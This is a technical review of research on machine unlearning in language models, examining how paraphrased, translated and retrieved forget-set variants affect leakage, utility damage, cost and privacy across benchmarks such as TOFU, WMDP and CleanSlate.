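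Grammar causes a similar problem. In Estonian, a full-sentence answer would use "Tartus", meaning "in Tartu", while a short answer might use "Tartu". The forget set should probably include both forms.

Lizzo and Heck had bilingual reviewers check 400 translated examples per language from their version of TOFU for changed names, facts and answers. The pass rate was 99.25% for Italian and 98.75% for Spanish, but 96.5% for Hindi and 95.5% for Chinese. Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters had the lowest rates, at 94.25% and 93.25%. At those rates, a forget set of 400 questions would contain about 3 faulty variants in Italian and 27 in Latin-letter Chinese.

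TOFU probably makes translation errors such as misspelt names look less harmful than they are. Xiang and colleagues used the same translations to teach the facts, unlearn them and test them, so an author's name that was misspelt in translation was misspelt the same way throughout. A model learns a real person's name from text written by other people, who may spell it differently from the translation. A developer should therefore take the spelling from newspapers or encyclopedias in each language, and check that the original model can answer the translated question before adding it to the forget set.

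## When do more variants stop helping?

A translation gives the model new words to unlearn, but a tenth English paraphrase may only repeat the phrasing of the first nine. A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a generator has 20 kinds of phrasing and uses each equally often. The number of kinds that K variants of one fact cover is, on average:

covered kinds = 20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

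If a generator produces 20 kinds of variant with equal probability, five variants cover about 4.5 kinds on average, 20 cover 12.8 and 60 cover 19.1. The chance that the next variant is a new kind is 77% after five variants, 36% after 20 and 5% after 60. Coverage is lower if the generator produces one kind more often than the others. If half its output is one kind and the other 19 kinds share the rest equally, 20 variants cover about 8.9 kinds and 60 cover 16.2.

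Generating more variants doesn't cover the kinds of variant that the generator never produces. If it writes only direct questions about Mara Ilves, a thousand variants will all be direct questions. If there are 20 kinds and the developer can list them, it is much better to request each one by name, because 20 variants then cover them all.

Worst-case leakage levels off later than average coverage. If forgetting never spreads from one kind of phrasing to another and a tester tries every kind, the fact leaks when even one kind is uncovered. With 60 variants, average coverage is 95%, but the chance that all 20 kinds are covered is only 36%. About 100 variants raise that chance to 89%. In real models some forgetting does spread between phrasings, so these figures illustrate diminishing returns and don't predict leakage.

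### One description or three

The most direct evidence on the number of variants comes from *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), although the study was designed to test whether the way a model learns a fact affects how easily it can unlearn it. The researchers taught models facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts, using three forget sets: the exact text used in teaching, one new description of each fact, or three new descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

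Most runs used Eval-DU+, a set of 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and the models had to forget 100 of these facts. The others used TOFU+, an extension of TOFU, with 40 question-answer pairs to forget.

One unlearning method was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, first trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it has overlearned the facts, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

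new weights = original weights − α × (overtrained weights − original weights)

A larger α gives stronger forgetting and more damage. Since both methods can run at many strengths, Wu and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves. At each strength they measured the average probability of the correct completion for the facts to be forgotten and for the facts to be kept, using descriptions that appeared in neither teaching nor unlearning. They divided both averages by their starting values, plotted one against the other, and took the area under the curve:

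Norm-AUC = ∫₀¹ R(u) du

Here u is the share of the unwanted knowledge that remains, and R(u) is the share of the wanted knowledge that remains at that point. The result is the average share of wanted knowledge that survives, over every level of forgetting from none to complete. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, and 1 would mean perfectly selective forgetting. These are the scores:

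| Model and facts | Descriptions in teaching | Gradient ascent: exact text | One new | Three new | Task vector: exact text | One new | Three new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Eval-DU+ | One | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| | Three | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, Eval-DU+ | One | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| | Three | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
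| Gemma 2 2B, Eval-DU+ | One | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | Three | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU+ | One | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | Three | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Wu and colleagues stress the effect of teaching. Teaching with three paraphrases raises the score by 0.03 on average, comparing each "three" row in the table with the "one" row above it. The table also shows that widening the forget set from one new description to three raises the score by the same average amount.

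The gain in that second average differs between the methods. Using three descriptions adds 0.01 with gradient ascent and 0.05 with task vectors. Gradient ascent ran for up to 75 steps regardless of the forget set, so on Eval-DU+ it made about six passes over 100 descriptions or two passes over 300. The task-vector runs always made 20 passes, so three descriptions meant three times as many updates. The larger gain therefore came with extra training. The two methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that training length caused the gain, but that explanation fits the comparison on LPF, where paraphrases hardly reduced leakage once the number of steps was equal.

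The scores have no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be chance. TOFU+ is also a weak test here because the models gave reworded TOFU+ answers a probability of only 0.12 to 0.16 before any unlearning, and unlearning could not lower that by much.

Changing the wording without adding more text helped somewhat. Among models taught with one description, unlearning with one new description beat unlearning with the exact text in six of eight cases, and by 0.02 on average over all eight. The test used a third wording, so a developer who lacks the original training text may lose little by writing a new description.

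### When the model learned the fact in many wordings

Variants might matter more when the model learned a fact in several forms. In the conference version of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) separately paraphrased the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept when teaching them to the model. Paraphrasing only the facts to be forgotten made unlearning less selective in 19 of 20 comparisons. Paraphrasing only the facts to be kept usually made it more selective, and paraphrasing both gave a net improvement. The earlier advice to paraphrase all the training data therefore works largely because it protects the facts to be kept.

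A fact taught with three descriptions also appeared three times as often in training, so its resistance to unlearning could come from repetition as much as from varied wording. Either way, well-known facts resemble this harder case, because a model has seen them many times and in many forms.

Even then, widening the forget set helped only slightly more. For facts taught in one wording, using three new descriptions instead of one raised the score by an average of 0.02 with gradient ascent and 0.03 with task vectors. For facts taught in three wordings, the gains were 0.02 and 0.04. With GradDiff, which Wu and colleagues added in the conference version, the gains were between 0.004 and 0.03.

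Variants helped even less when the model had learned the target facts from paragraphs that also contained other facts. In one set of runs, each paragraph summarised everything about one person, and the forget set covered only some of those facts. Gradient ascent with one new description scored 0.50 on Eval-DU+ for Llama 2 and 0.47 for Gemma, so it removed the target facts and the facts meant to be kept at about the same rate. With three descriptions, it scored 0.49 and 0.45.

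Two other changes worked better. Giving each fact its own sentence in the training paragraphs raised the scores with three descriptions to 0.60 and 0.57. Including every fact about a person in the forget set gave scores of 0.55 and 0.56. If Mara Ilves's birthplace and her prize are entangled in the model because they shared sentences in its training data, ten more ways of stating the birthplace may not separate them.

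### Replacing every example with a rewrite

If rewording an example changes what the model learns from it, replacing the whole forget set with rewrites should change what the model forgets. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) tested this by having the original model rewrite each example more clearly and concisely without changing its meaning. Each rewrite replaced its original, so the forget set kept the same number of examples.

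On WMDP's biosecurity questions, RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr 7B from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original text and to 31.4% with the rewrites. General knowledge was nearly the same in both cases. Over 93% of the questions that the two models got wrong were the same. Two models guessing independently would share at most about two-thirds of their errors, so the overlap is well above chance, although it might also arise because both damaged models favour the same answer letter.

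Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning follows "deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns", but their results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that unlearning depends largely on particular words. They asked a language model to mark the words in each example that mattered most to the topic, and found that the rewrites kept 94.5% of them. A rewrite of a passage about vaccine delivery, for example, still contains "measles", "anthrax" and "Ebola". Training on the marked words alone worked about as well as training on the full text. Hiding a random 30% of each text's tokens also made little difference, but hiding more weakened the forgetting.

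The experiment gives developers a reason to expect little benefit from adding rewrites to the originals. If a rewrite removes nearly the same knowledge as its original, training on both for the same total number of steps should work about as well as training on either alone. But Wang and colleagues did not test the combination. Two texts that work equally well alone could still complement each other, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions would not show whether combining them reduced leakage in other formats.

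The results on the Harry Potter books suggest that the originals and the rewrites aren't fully interchangeable. NPO reduced both verbatim recall and correct answers about the books to near zero with either forget set, but the score on retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the originals and to 50.7 with the rewrites. MUSE also tests privacy, measured by whether an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data. The privacy score, which should be close to zero, improved from −57.5 to −42.1 with the originals but only to −53.4 with the rewrites. Training against a rewrite may leave more of the statistical trace of the original wording, which would be a reason to keep the originals in the forget set.

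Unlearning worked less well when the rewrites were poor. Wang and colleagues tested rewrites containing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that some companies add to generated text to identify its source. When they made one kind of watermark so strong that sentences became ungrammatical, biosecurity accuracy after RMU was 37.6%, compared with 31.3% with a weak watermark (lower accuracy means better unlearning). A developer who pushes a generator to produce increasingly strange variants could have the same problem.

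### A twentieth of the forget set

Reducing a forget set is another way to find out how much of it is redundant. In April 2025, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, unlearned the WMDP topics with random subsets. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that does the work of the whole. The standard biosecurity forget set has 600 articles, so 5% of it is 30 articles. These are the percentages of WMDP questions that Zephyr 7B answered correctly, with the results for random subsets averaged over five draws:

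| Topic and method | Before unlearning | All 600 articles | 60 articles | 30 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, RMU | 64.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Biosecurity, NPO | 64.7 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.8 |

Accuracy on general knowledge stayed within two points of the full-set result. Selecting articles by more elaborate methods, such as by how strongly the model had memorised them, worked little or no better than selecting them at random.

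This result depended on the number of training steps. RMU normally makes one pass through the 600 articles. Pal and colleagues kept the total number of updates the same by giving it 10 passes through 60 articles, 20 through 30 and 100 through six. After a single pass, the small sets did not match the full one, and with six articles RMU needed more than 70 passes to do so. Using 600 articles instead of 30 therefore added almost nothing when training was equally long.

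Pal and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model extract the words most relevant to biosecurity from the small sets, and trained on only those words, in their original order. After 300 passes, this produced most of the forgetting that training on the full articles did. They suggest that the articles overlap heavily in content, and that the effect might be much weaker if each article contained independent information.

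### Why a small set can suffice and variety can still matter

Most of the apparent conflict between these results and the claim that varied forget sets work better arises because the experiments changed different things. Pal and colleagues changed the number of articles, while Zhu and colleagues kept the number of pieces at 20,000 and changed how repetitive they were. Zhu and colleagues' most varied textbooks gave the best average results on two of three topics. Thirty articles by different scientists may well contain more variety than thousands of passages from one generator.

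How many texts are needed also depends on the target. WMDP unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge of a whole field, and RMU disrupts the model's processing of any text that resembles the forget set. After unlearning, the models in Pal and colleagues' examples continued passages on biology with strings of symbols. Thirty articles are probably enough to cover the field's vocabulary. But if the request is to remove 400 separate facts about Mara Ilves and other people, a subset that omits her birthplace may leave the model able to answer "Tartu". Li and colleagues found that forgetting weakened when the forget set covered less of what the model knew about a person. The coreset results support using fewer texts about a topic, or fewer variants per fact, but not dropping facts from the list.

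WMDP's questions also can't distinguish between very good forget sets, because many of the results above are within three points of the 25% expected from guessing. Differences might appear on tests that are easier for the models.

Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on up to 600 examples of school mathematics or news articles, neither of which teaches biosecurity. All the models regained some of the forgotten knowledge, but those unlearned with small sets sometimes regained it faster and more fully than those unlearned with larger sets. This was clearest when the forgotten subject was biosecurity and the new training was on mathematics. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, varied paraphrases also showed their largest benefit in resistance to relearning. Enlarging the forget set may therefore continue to improve resistance to relearning after it stops reducing leakage on ordinary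 questions.

A larger forget set did not protect better against every attack. Pal and colleagues also used an automated search for strings of text that make a model output the information it was trained to unlearn. This attack raised biosecurity accuracy by about 22 points for the model unlearned on all 600 articles and 21 points for those unlearned on 30.

### The missing curve

None of these studies plots worst-case leakage against the number of variants per fact. Wu and colleagues tried only one and three variants, and they measured average probabilities rather than the worst case. Liu and colleagues came closest to a full curve by testing Recover-to-Forget with one to eight views, but they tested only the target prompts, with a single update per request. BiForget's stopping rule is based on the variety of the text, not on leakage, so it can't show where the benefit ends either.

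To measure how leakage changes with the number of variants, researchers could unlearn the same facts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 variants each. Every fact would appear 64 times in each run, so one run would repeat a single wording 64 times and another would use 64 wordings once each. The researchers would use a second generator to write test questions, some in the question types of the forget set and some in held-out types. They would plot worst-case leakage separately for the two groups. They would also need to compare models with similar retain accuracy, since a badly damaged model leaks little.

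Repeating the runs with only 16 exposures per fact, and up to 16 variants, would show whether variants matter more when training is short. A parallel series of runs, in which the developer requests each kind of phrasing by name, would separate the effect of the number of variants from that of their range of phrasing.

Finding where the curve flattens requires a large enough set of facts. If 20% of facts leak, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 facts and 2 points with 400, so LPF's 100 questions would be too few to detect most of the small gains expected beyond the first few variants. If the curve were flat from the first variant onwards, repeating one wording would be enough. If leakage fell for the trained question types but stayed high for the held-out ones, the developer would need new types of question, and more paraphrases of the trained types would not help.

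## What does a wider forget set cost?

Each variant adds training updates that push the model away from a fact but also change weights it uses for other things, so extra variants can reduce utility. Utility can also fall if a variant contains text about the wrong fact or if the model learns to refuse questions of a certain form. Variants also take time to write and check, and an outside generator must be given the facts.

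### How variants damage other knowledge

If the developer keeps the number of passes fixed, training on fifteen variants of each fact takes fifteen times as many updates. With gradient ascent, many of those updates only damage the model, and even NPO harmed the model in the long runs on LPF. Drawing one variant of each fact per pass avoids the extra updates. For long passages, the developer can also apply the forget loss to only some of the words. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that this preserved much more utility across six unlearning methods.

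Some variants stray into neighbouring facts. For example, a forget set about where Mara Ilves was born might include a question about where she studied. A developer who tests only general knowledge can miss that the model has lost these other facts about her. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes an unlearning method that relies on reference points called anchors. Cutting their number from 5,000 to 512 lowered one score for abilities close to the forgotten subject from 41.8 to 37.0, while general knowledge hardly changed.

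The model can also learn to refuse questions because of their form. If the forget set pairs hundreds of birthplace questions with "I don't know", the simplest behavior for the model to learn is to decline all birthplace questions. Refusal training on Llama 3 had a similar effect in Ye and colleagues' tests, where it suppressed facts the model should keep almost as much as facts it should forget. Each question type the developer adds is another form the model could learn to refuse.

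Multiple-choice variants also risk making a model worse at using a forgotten fact that the user supplies, because they train it against an answer printed in its prompt. Unlearned models already have trouble with this. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gave unlearned models the fact in the prompt and scored their answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for a small Gemma model and 0.62 for Qwen3 8B, and below 0.05 with RMU. An addition to the unlearning methods raised the averages to 0.98 and 0.97 and changed scores on direct questions by only two or three points, so this damage is avoidable.

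### Which neighbouring questions lose most

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, had models unlearn 150 questions about ten famous people, then compared the damage to the models' answers on three other groups of questions. If J. K. Rowling is one of the ten, the first group covers people closely linked to her, such as Emma Watson, and the second covers people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The third has the same form as the forget questions but covers unrelated people, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

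To identify questions of the same form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and then used the same edit-based similarity score as Yoon and colleagues. Questions in the third group had a similarity of at least 0.75 to the forget questions, and those in the other two groups had at most 0.4. They also adjusted the training so that every method forgot a similar amount. Their utility score averages four measures of how well the model still answers. These are the percentages of that score that each group lost, calculated from the published results:

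| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions of the same form lost the most with every method, though the other groups also lost a lot. Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than subject, but their TOFU results do not support this. On TOFU, questions in a different form about other authors lost more than questions of the same form under gradient ascent (42% against 35%), refusal training (71% against 64%) and DPO (55% against 42%). Both groups lost 61% under NPO. Each TOFU group had only 34 questions, so neither pattern is certain.

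Chang and Lee also paraphrased the questions about real people before testing. The gap shrank but did not disappear. Under gradient ascent, questions that had originally shared the form of the forget set lost 56%, and the others lost 49%. If the model had only learned to reject particular wording, it should have answered the paraphrased questions normally. But questions of the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact, so the model may have learned to withhold birth dates, for example, however the question is worded. In that case, paraphrasing the forget questions would not stop the model from withholding other people's birth dates.

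### Varying the retain set in the same ways

Including questions of the same form in the retain set should counteract this damage. An update against "Where was Mara Ilves born?" changes both how the model handles birthplace questions in general and what it associates with Ilves. Training the model to keep answering "Where was Jaan Kross born?" counteracts the general change without affecting the one specific to Ilves.

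Chang and Lee used each of their three groups in turn as the retain set. The table gives the average loss over the four unlearning methods, with next-word prediction as the retain term:

| Retain set | Loss on linked people | Loss on same profession | Loss on same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 66% |
| Linked people | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Same profession | 57% | 55% | 62% |
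| Same question form | 54% | 50% | 47% |

Retain questions of the same form reduced the loss on such questions by 19 points and protected the other two groups about as well as the other retain sets did. With the other common retain term, which keeps predictions close to the original model's, they protected all three groups best. Either of the other retain sets, used with that term, was hardly better than none.

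The benefit was not universal. With NPO and next-word prediction, the score on questions of the same form was 0.37 with or without same-form retain data, and 0.41 with retain data from the same profession. Chang and Lee also used the same groups for training and testing, so part of the gain may come from practice on the test questions. (The retain set of people in the same profession barely helped its own group, which suggests that practice alone does not explain the result.)

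It is sensible to vary the retain data in the same ways as the forget data. If the forget set contains multiple-choice questions and Estonian translations about Mara Ilves, the retain set should contain both for other novelists. Xiang and colleagues translated both sets, Singh and colleagues paraphrased both, and retained knowledge mostly held steady or improved, which is consistent with this approach. Neither group tested a varied forget set with an unvaried retain set, so their results don't isolate the benefit of varying the retain data.

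Retain data that matches the forget set in form is safer than retain data that matches it in content, which *The WMDP Benchmark* found can restore the unwanted knowledge. Matching the form may still have a drawback, since training on full-name questions about other authors brought back the forgotten names in Yoon and colleagues' relearning experiments. The forget term opposes this effect during unlearning but would be absent from a final round of training on the retain set alone, so the developer should test for leakage again after such a round.

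The retain set may not need to be large. *RA$^2$* cut a set of 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 while showing the model the same total number of examples, and the general knowledge score was 56.6% with the full set and 56.0% with the small one. The score was 52.9% with 250 passages, so it varies by several points for no obvious reason, but it does not decline steadily as the set shrinks. But 25 passages cannot cover many question types, and scores for knowledge near the forgotten subject rose in some cases and fell in others.

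### When varied data does less damage

A varied forget set can also reduce damage to the model if it achieves the same forgetting in fewer steps. Yoon and colleagues saw this on TOFU, using gradient ascent on nearly identical questions with long, templated answers. Paraphrasing did not consistently reduce the number of steps on LPF's short answers. Adding data without controlling the number of steps was associated with greater damage in Ji and colleagues' NPO runs and in Xu and colleagues' Harry Potter comparison. A developer therefore benefits from faster forgetting only by stopping earlier, for example by testing for leakage every few dozen updates and stopping when it no longer falls.

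TOFU may also make forgetting look easier than it is. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning has a stronger effect on knowledge of people introduced by later fine-tuning, as in TOFU, than on knowledge of people from the model's original training. Removing facts about real people could therefore require more updates and cause more damage.

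*UPCORE* (2025) finds that a wider spread of forget examples in the model's internal activations is associated with a greater loss of utility, and that removing the outliers before unlearning reduces the loss. This appears to contradict the idea that variety helps, but text can vary in wording without varying much in its activations. Fifteen paraphrases about Mara Ilves may differ greatly in wording and still produce similar activations, while a stray passage about Estonian tax law would produce different ones. Removing outliers could therefore remove bad variants, but it could also discard useful variants such as translations and unusual question types.

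### Forgetting songs from retrieved text

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested a different way to widen a forget set, by searching for real text that overlaps with the unwanted material. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, appeared in August 2026 and covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The aim is to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word without removing its knowledge about the work or its ability to reproduce others.

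They divided each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the first half, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact second half. For each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, they requested the removal of up to 50 works that the model could partly reproduce.

The forget set came from a search of part of a pretraining corpus with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Searching for song lyrics this way also finds many documents that aren't lyrics pages. The words of "Never Gonna Give You Up", for example, appear in a restaurant review, a computer program and a newspaper report about a flash mob.

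After unlearning with SimNPO, the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21% for the requested works and 23% for works that should have been untouched. The drops varied widely between models. The largest model, Olmo 3 32B, lost 43% of the extractable passages from the requested works and 31% of those from the others, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 29% and 51%.

Jha and colleagues then skipped the search and trained directly on the passages used in the test. Even this "evaluation-aware" forget set did not make the removal selective. It reduced extractable passages by 99% for the requested works, but also by 86% for the others. Accuracy on questions about the works' content fell by 6.5 points, and the average over six general tests fell by 5.5 points.

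They also repeated the comparison with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a copy of the original whose scores for the forgotten tokens have been lowered. These are averages for three of the models:

| Method | Forget set | Fall in requested works | Fall in other works | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | BM25 | 11% | 19% | −0.2 |
| | Evaluation-aware | 100% | 85% | −5.1 |
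| UNDIAL | BM25 | 98% | 84% | −1.3 |
| | Evaluation-aware | 100% | 84% | +0.1 |
| RMU | BM25 | 33% | 36% | −12.7 |
| | Evaluation-aware | 68% | 66% | −5.9 |

For these three models, the evaluation-aware sets had about three to four times as many passages as the BM25 sets. Each method made a fixed number of passes over its set, so the larger sets also led to more updates. Yet with UNDIAL and RMU, the evaluation-aware sets harmed performance on the general tests less than the BM25 sets did, which the number of updates can't explain. The BM25 sets probably did more harm because the retrieved documents contain ordinary prose around the quoted lyrics, and unlearning that prose damages the model's general use of language.

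The damage to other songs also fits the rule about retain data. The retain set in every run was 1,646 Wikipedia passages, which did not train the model to reproduce lyrics. Adding lyrics from other songs might have limited the damage, but Jha and colleagues did not try this.

These results are for retrieved text, not generated variants. A retrieved segment can be up to 2,000 characters long and mostly about something else, whereas a paraphrase of "Where was Mara Ilves born?" is one sentence about one fact. The percentages therefore don't indicate how much damage paraphrases would do, but long synthetic passages could do similar damage if much of their text is unrelated to the target fact.

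### Time and computing for 100 facts

Suppose a developer wants to remove 100 facts using 15 variants of each, and follows the rule above by preparing 100 retain facts in the same 15 forms. That makes 3,000 short texts. The following estimate assumes 50 tokens per text and an eight-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 200 generator calls, one per fact | 150,000 tokens of output |
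| Automatic checks | 6,000 short calls, two per text | 1.2 million tokens |
| Human check of every text | 30 seconds each | 25 hours |
| Human check of one text in ten | 30 seconds each | 2.5 hours |
| One training run | 60 exposures per fact, about 190 updates | 5 minutes on one data-centre GPU |

The two automatic checks test whether the source sentence settles the answer and whether the original model can answer correctly. Writing and automatically checking the 3,000 texts would cost less than $10 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Human checking is the main expense. Checking a tenth of the texts by hand shows how common errors are but leaves most of them in place. At an error rate of 5%, about 150 of the 3,000 texts would be faulty.

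The training figure assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, and a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. It covers 6,000 forget examples and 6,000 retain examples, in batches of 32 of each, so each of the 1,500 variants appears four times. Sixty passes through the variants would instead take about 2,800 updates and 70 minutes, with a greater risk of damage. Tuning multiplies either figure by the number of trials. At five minutes each, the 27 trials per method in *OpenUnlearning* would take a little over two hours, plus the time to test every resulting model.

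A request to forget a whole person is much larger. *Opt-Out* (2024) collected 15,651 forget examples (about 780 per person) and 90,954 retain examples for 20 people. With 15 variants of each forget example, checking one person's full forget set by hand would take almost 100 hours. *CURaTE* (2026) argues that the time needed to assemble retain data is a reason to avoid methods that need such data, especially when a developer must act on a request quickly.

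Retrieval requires less writing but a computer with much more memory. Jha and colleagues trained on one or two GPUs, but searching the corpora required all three terabytes of a computer's memory.

### Disclosing the facts to the generator

A developer who sends private facts to an outside generator discloses them again, in a list of exactly what the person wanted removed. Using an outside model to check the variants or grade the unlearned model's answers also discloses them. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their variants, and Chang and Lee used it to write their questions. This did no harm because the facts were about invented or famous people, but it would not be acceptable for a private person's medical history.

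Developers can avoid sending private details to an outside generator by running one on their own computers. Llama 3 8B wrote paraphrases nearly as useful as GPT-4o's for TOFU's simple questions. Alternatively, developers can replace the private details with placeholders before sending the questions. The outside generator would receive "Where was [PERSON] born?" and return 15 ways of asking it, and a local program would insert "Mara Ilves" and "Tartu". The same templates would work for every birthplace in the request, so there would also be less to write and check.

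Placeholders don't work for every fact. The question "Which [PERSON] won the national prize in 2009 for a novel about a lighthouse?" identifies its subject without a name. Translations may also need the real name, because its spelling and grammatical endings can change with the language. For such facts, a local generator is safer, even if its variants need more checking.

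## Does augmentation remove knowledge or only push leakage to untried questions?

Suppose a developer trains a model against forty variants of Mara Ilves's birthplace, and the model then fails every test question. The training may have destroyed the model's association between Mara Ilves and Tartu, so that no question can bring it back. Or the model may have learned to withhold the answer whenever a question resembles one of the forty. In that case the association survives, and nobody has yet asked the right question. These two hypotheses, removal and suppression, predict different results:

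| Test | Removal predicts | Suppression predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out question types | Leakage falls about as far as on the trained types | Leakage stays close to its starting level |
| Further training on harmless text | The fact stays lost | The fact returns |
| Questions that use the fact as a step, such as "Which river runs through Mara Ilves's birthplace?" | The model can't answer | The model answers "the Emajõgi" |
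| Deduction of the fact from retained facts | The model can still work out "Tartu" | The model can still work out "Tartu" |

Finding a leak is stronger evidence than finding none. If harmless text that never mentions Tartu brings the answer back, the model must have kept it, since it could not have learned the answer from that text. If the answer doesn't come back, the fact may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong text. Training can also weaken a fact without removing it, so real models may fall between the two columns.

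### Questions at growing distance from the original

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench, a benchmark whose questions become less similar to the forget set in stages. For the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, a rephrased question asks "Which person is Prince Charles's son?", and a subject-replaced question calls the father Charles Philip Arthur George. A reversed question asks who William's father is, and a one-hop question asks for the birthday of Charles's son. The models had unlearned only the original wording, so the results show the problem that augmentation is meant to solve, but not how well augmentation solves it.

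The clearest comparison uses an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are the probabilities it gave to the correct answer after unlearning, adjusted for answer length:

| Method | Original question | Rephrased | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 39% | 40% | 59% |
| DPO with a retain term | 43% | 43% | 56% |
| NPO with a retain term | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| RMU | 40% | 36% | 55% |

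Rephrasing made little difference, but one-hop questions raised the probability of the answer by 13 to 20 points across all eight methods tested, which fits suppression better than removal. However, the comparison lacks scores from before unlearning, so the one-hop answers may have been more probable from the start.

After gradient ascent, Phi-1.3B, a much smaller model, still gave the correct answer a probability of 70% on reversed questions, 83% on subject-replaced questions and 91% on one-hop questions. A model that had never learned the facts gave 17% to 19%. It is hard to tell whether the rise from 70% to 91% means that unlearning weakens steadily with distance from the original wording, because no score is given for that wording. The 91% is also surprisingly high for such a small model, since one-hop questions take two steps to answer. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model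 on the dataset, and if that included the one-hop questions, it could have memorised their answers separately.

The results on rephrased questions are weaker evidence of suppression than the benchmark's conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues write that existing methods struggle to generalise to new wordings, but on the 5% version of TOFU, all 13 left the answers with a lower probability on the rephrased questions than on the originals. With gradient ascent, for example, the probability was 60% on rephrased questions and 83% on the originals. On the Harry Potter questions, Llama 2 had hardly forgotten the answers even in the original wording. These models had failed to forget in any wording, perhaps because the researchers chose learning rates that preserved utility.

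They also used each layer's activations to predict the next token. After gradient ascent, the first word of the correct answer rose sharply in the ranking in the middle layers. This suggests that the model still retrieves the fact, although we would expect that from a model that has forgotten so little.

For a developer, the one-hop gap matters more than the rephrasing results. Ordinary paraphrases of a question about Mara Ilves's birthplace don't include questions about the river that runs through it. The developer could add some of these one-hop questions to the forget set and hold out others, such as one about the university in her birthplace. If leakage also fell on the held-out questions, that would be better evidence of removal than another fall on paraphrases.

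### Test text that moves away from the forget set

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, measured distance directly instead of defining types of question. Their procedure, Proximal Surrogate Generation, writes test sentences that derive from the forget set but are far from it in the model's own representation:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. It takes a sentence from the forget set and has the original model continue it.
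3. It alters the continuation to push its vector away from those of the forget set. The model then rephrases the result, with a preference for words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely.
4. After several rounds, it keeps the sentence only if it is fluent, if fine-tuning on the forget set made it more probable, and if it is far enough away. "Far enough" means that its average distance to the 100 nearest forget sentences is more than 1.5 times the usual distance within the forget set.

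Jia and colleagues applied this to a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and WMDP's biosecurity text. They unlearned each from three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using NPO and RMU. None of these 18 models had trained on variants. The researchers then scored each one with seven common measures of forgetting, on both the forget set and 100 of the new sentences:

difference = (mean score on new sentences − mean score on forget set) / pooled standard deviation

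A positive value means that the new sentences look less forgotten. Jia and colleagues count a measure as inconsistent if the difference exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). The new sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in nine. Of the 68, 38 came from the novel, which had 42 comparisons in total, and 15 each came from the comments and the biosecurity text.

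On Llama 3, the gap also grew for most measures as the researchers raised the minimum distance from one to two times the usual distance within the forget set. At the lowest setting, most differences were below 1 and some were near zero. This is the pattern expected from suppression, because forgetting fades as the text moves away from what the model unlearned.

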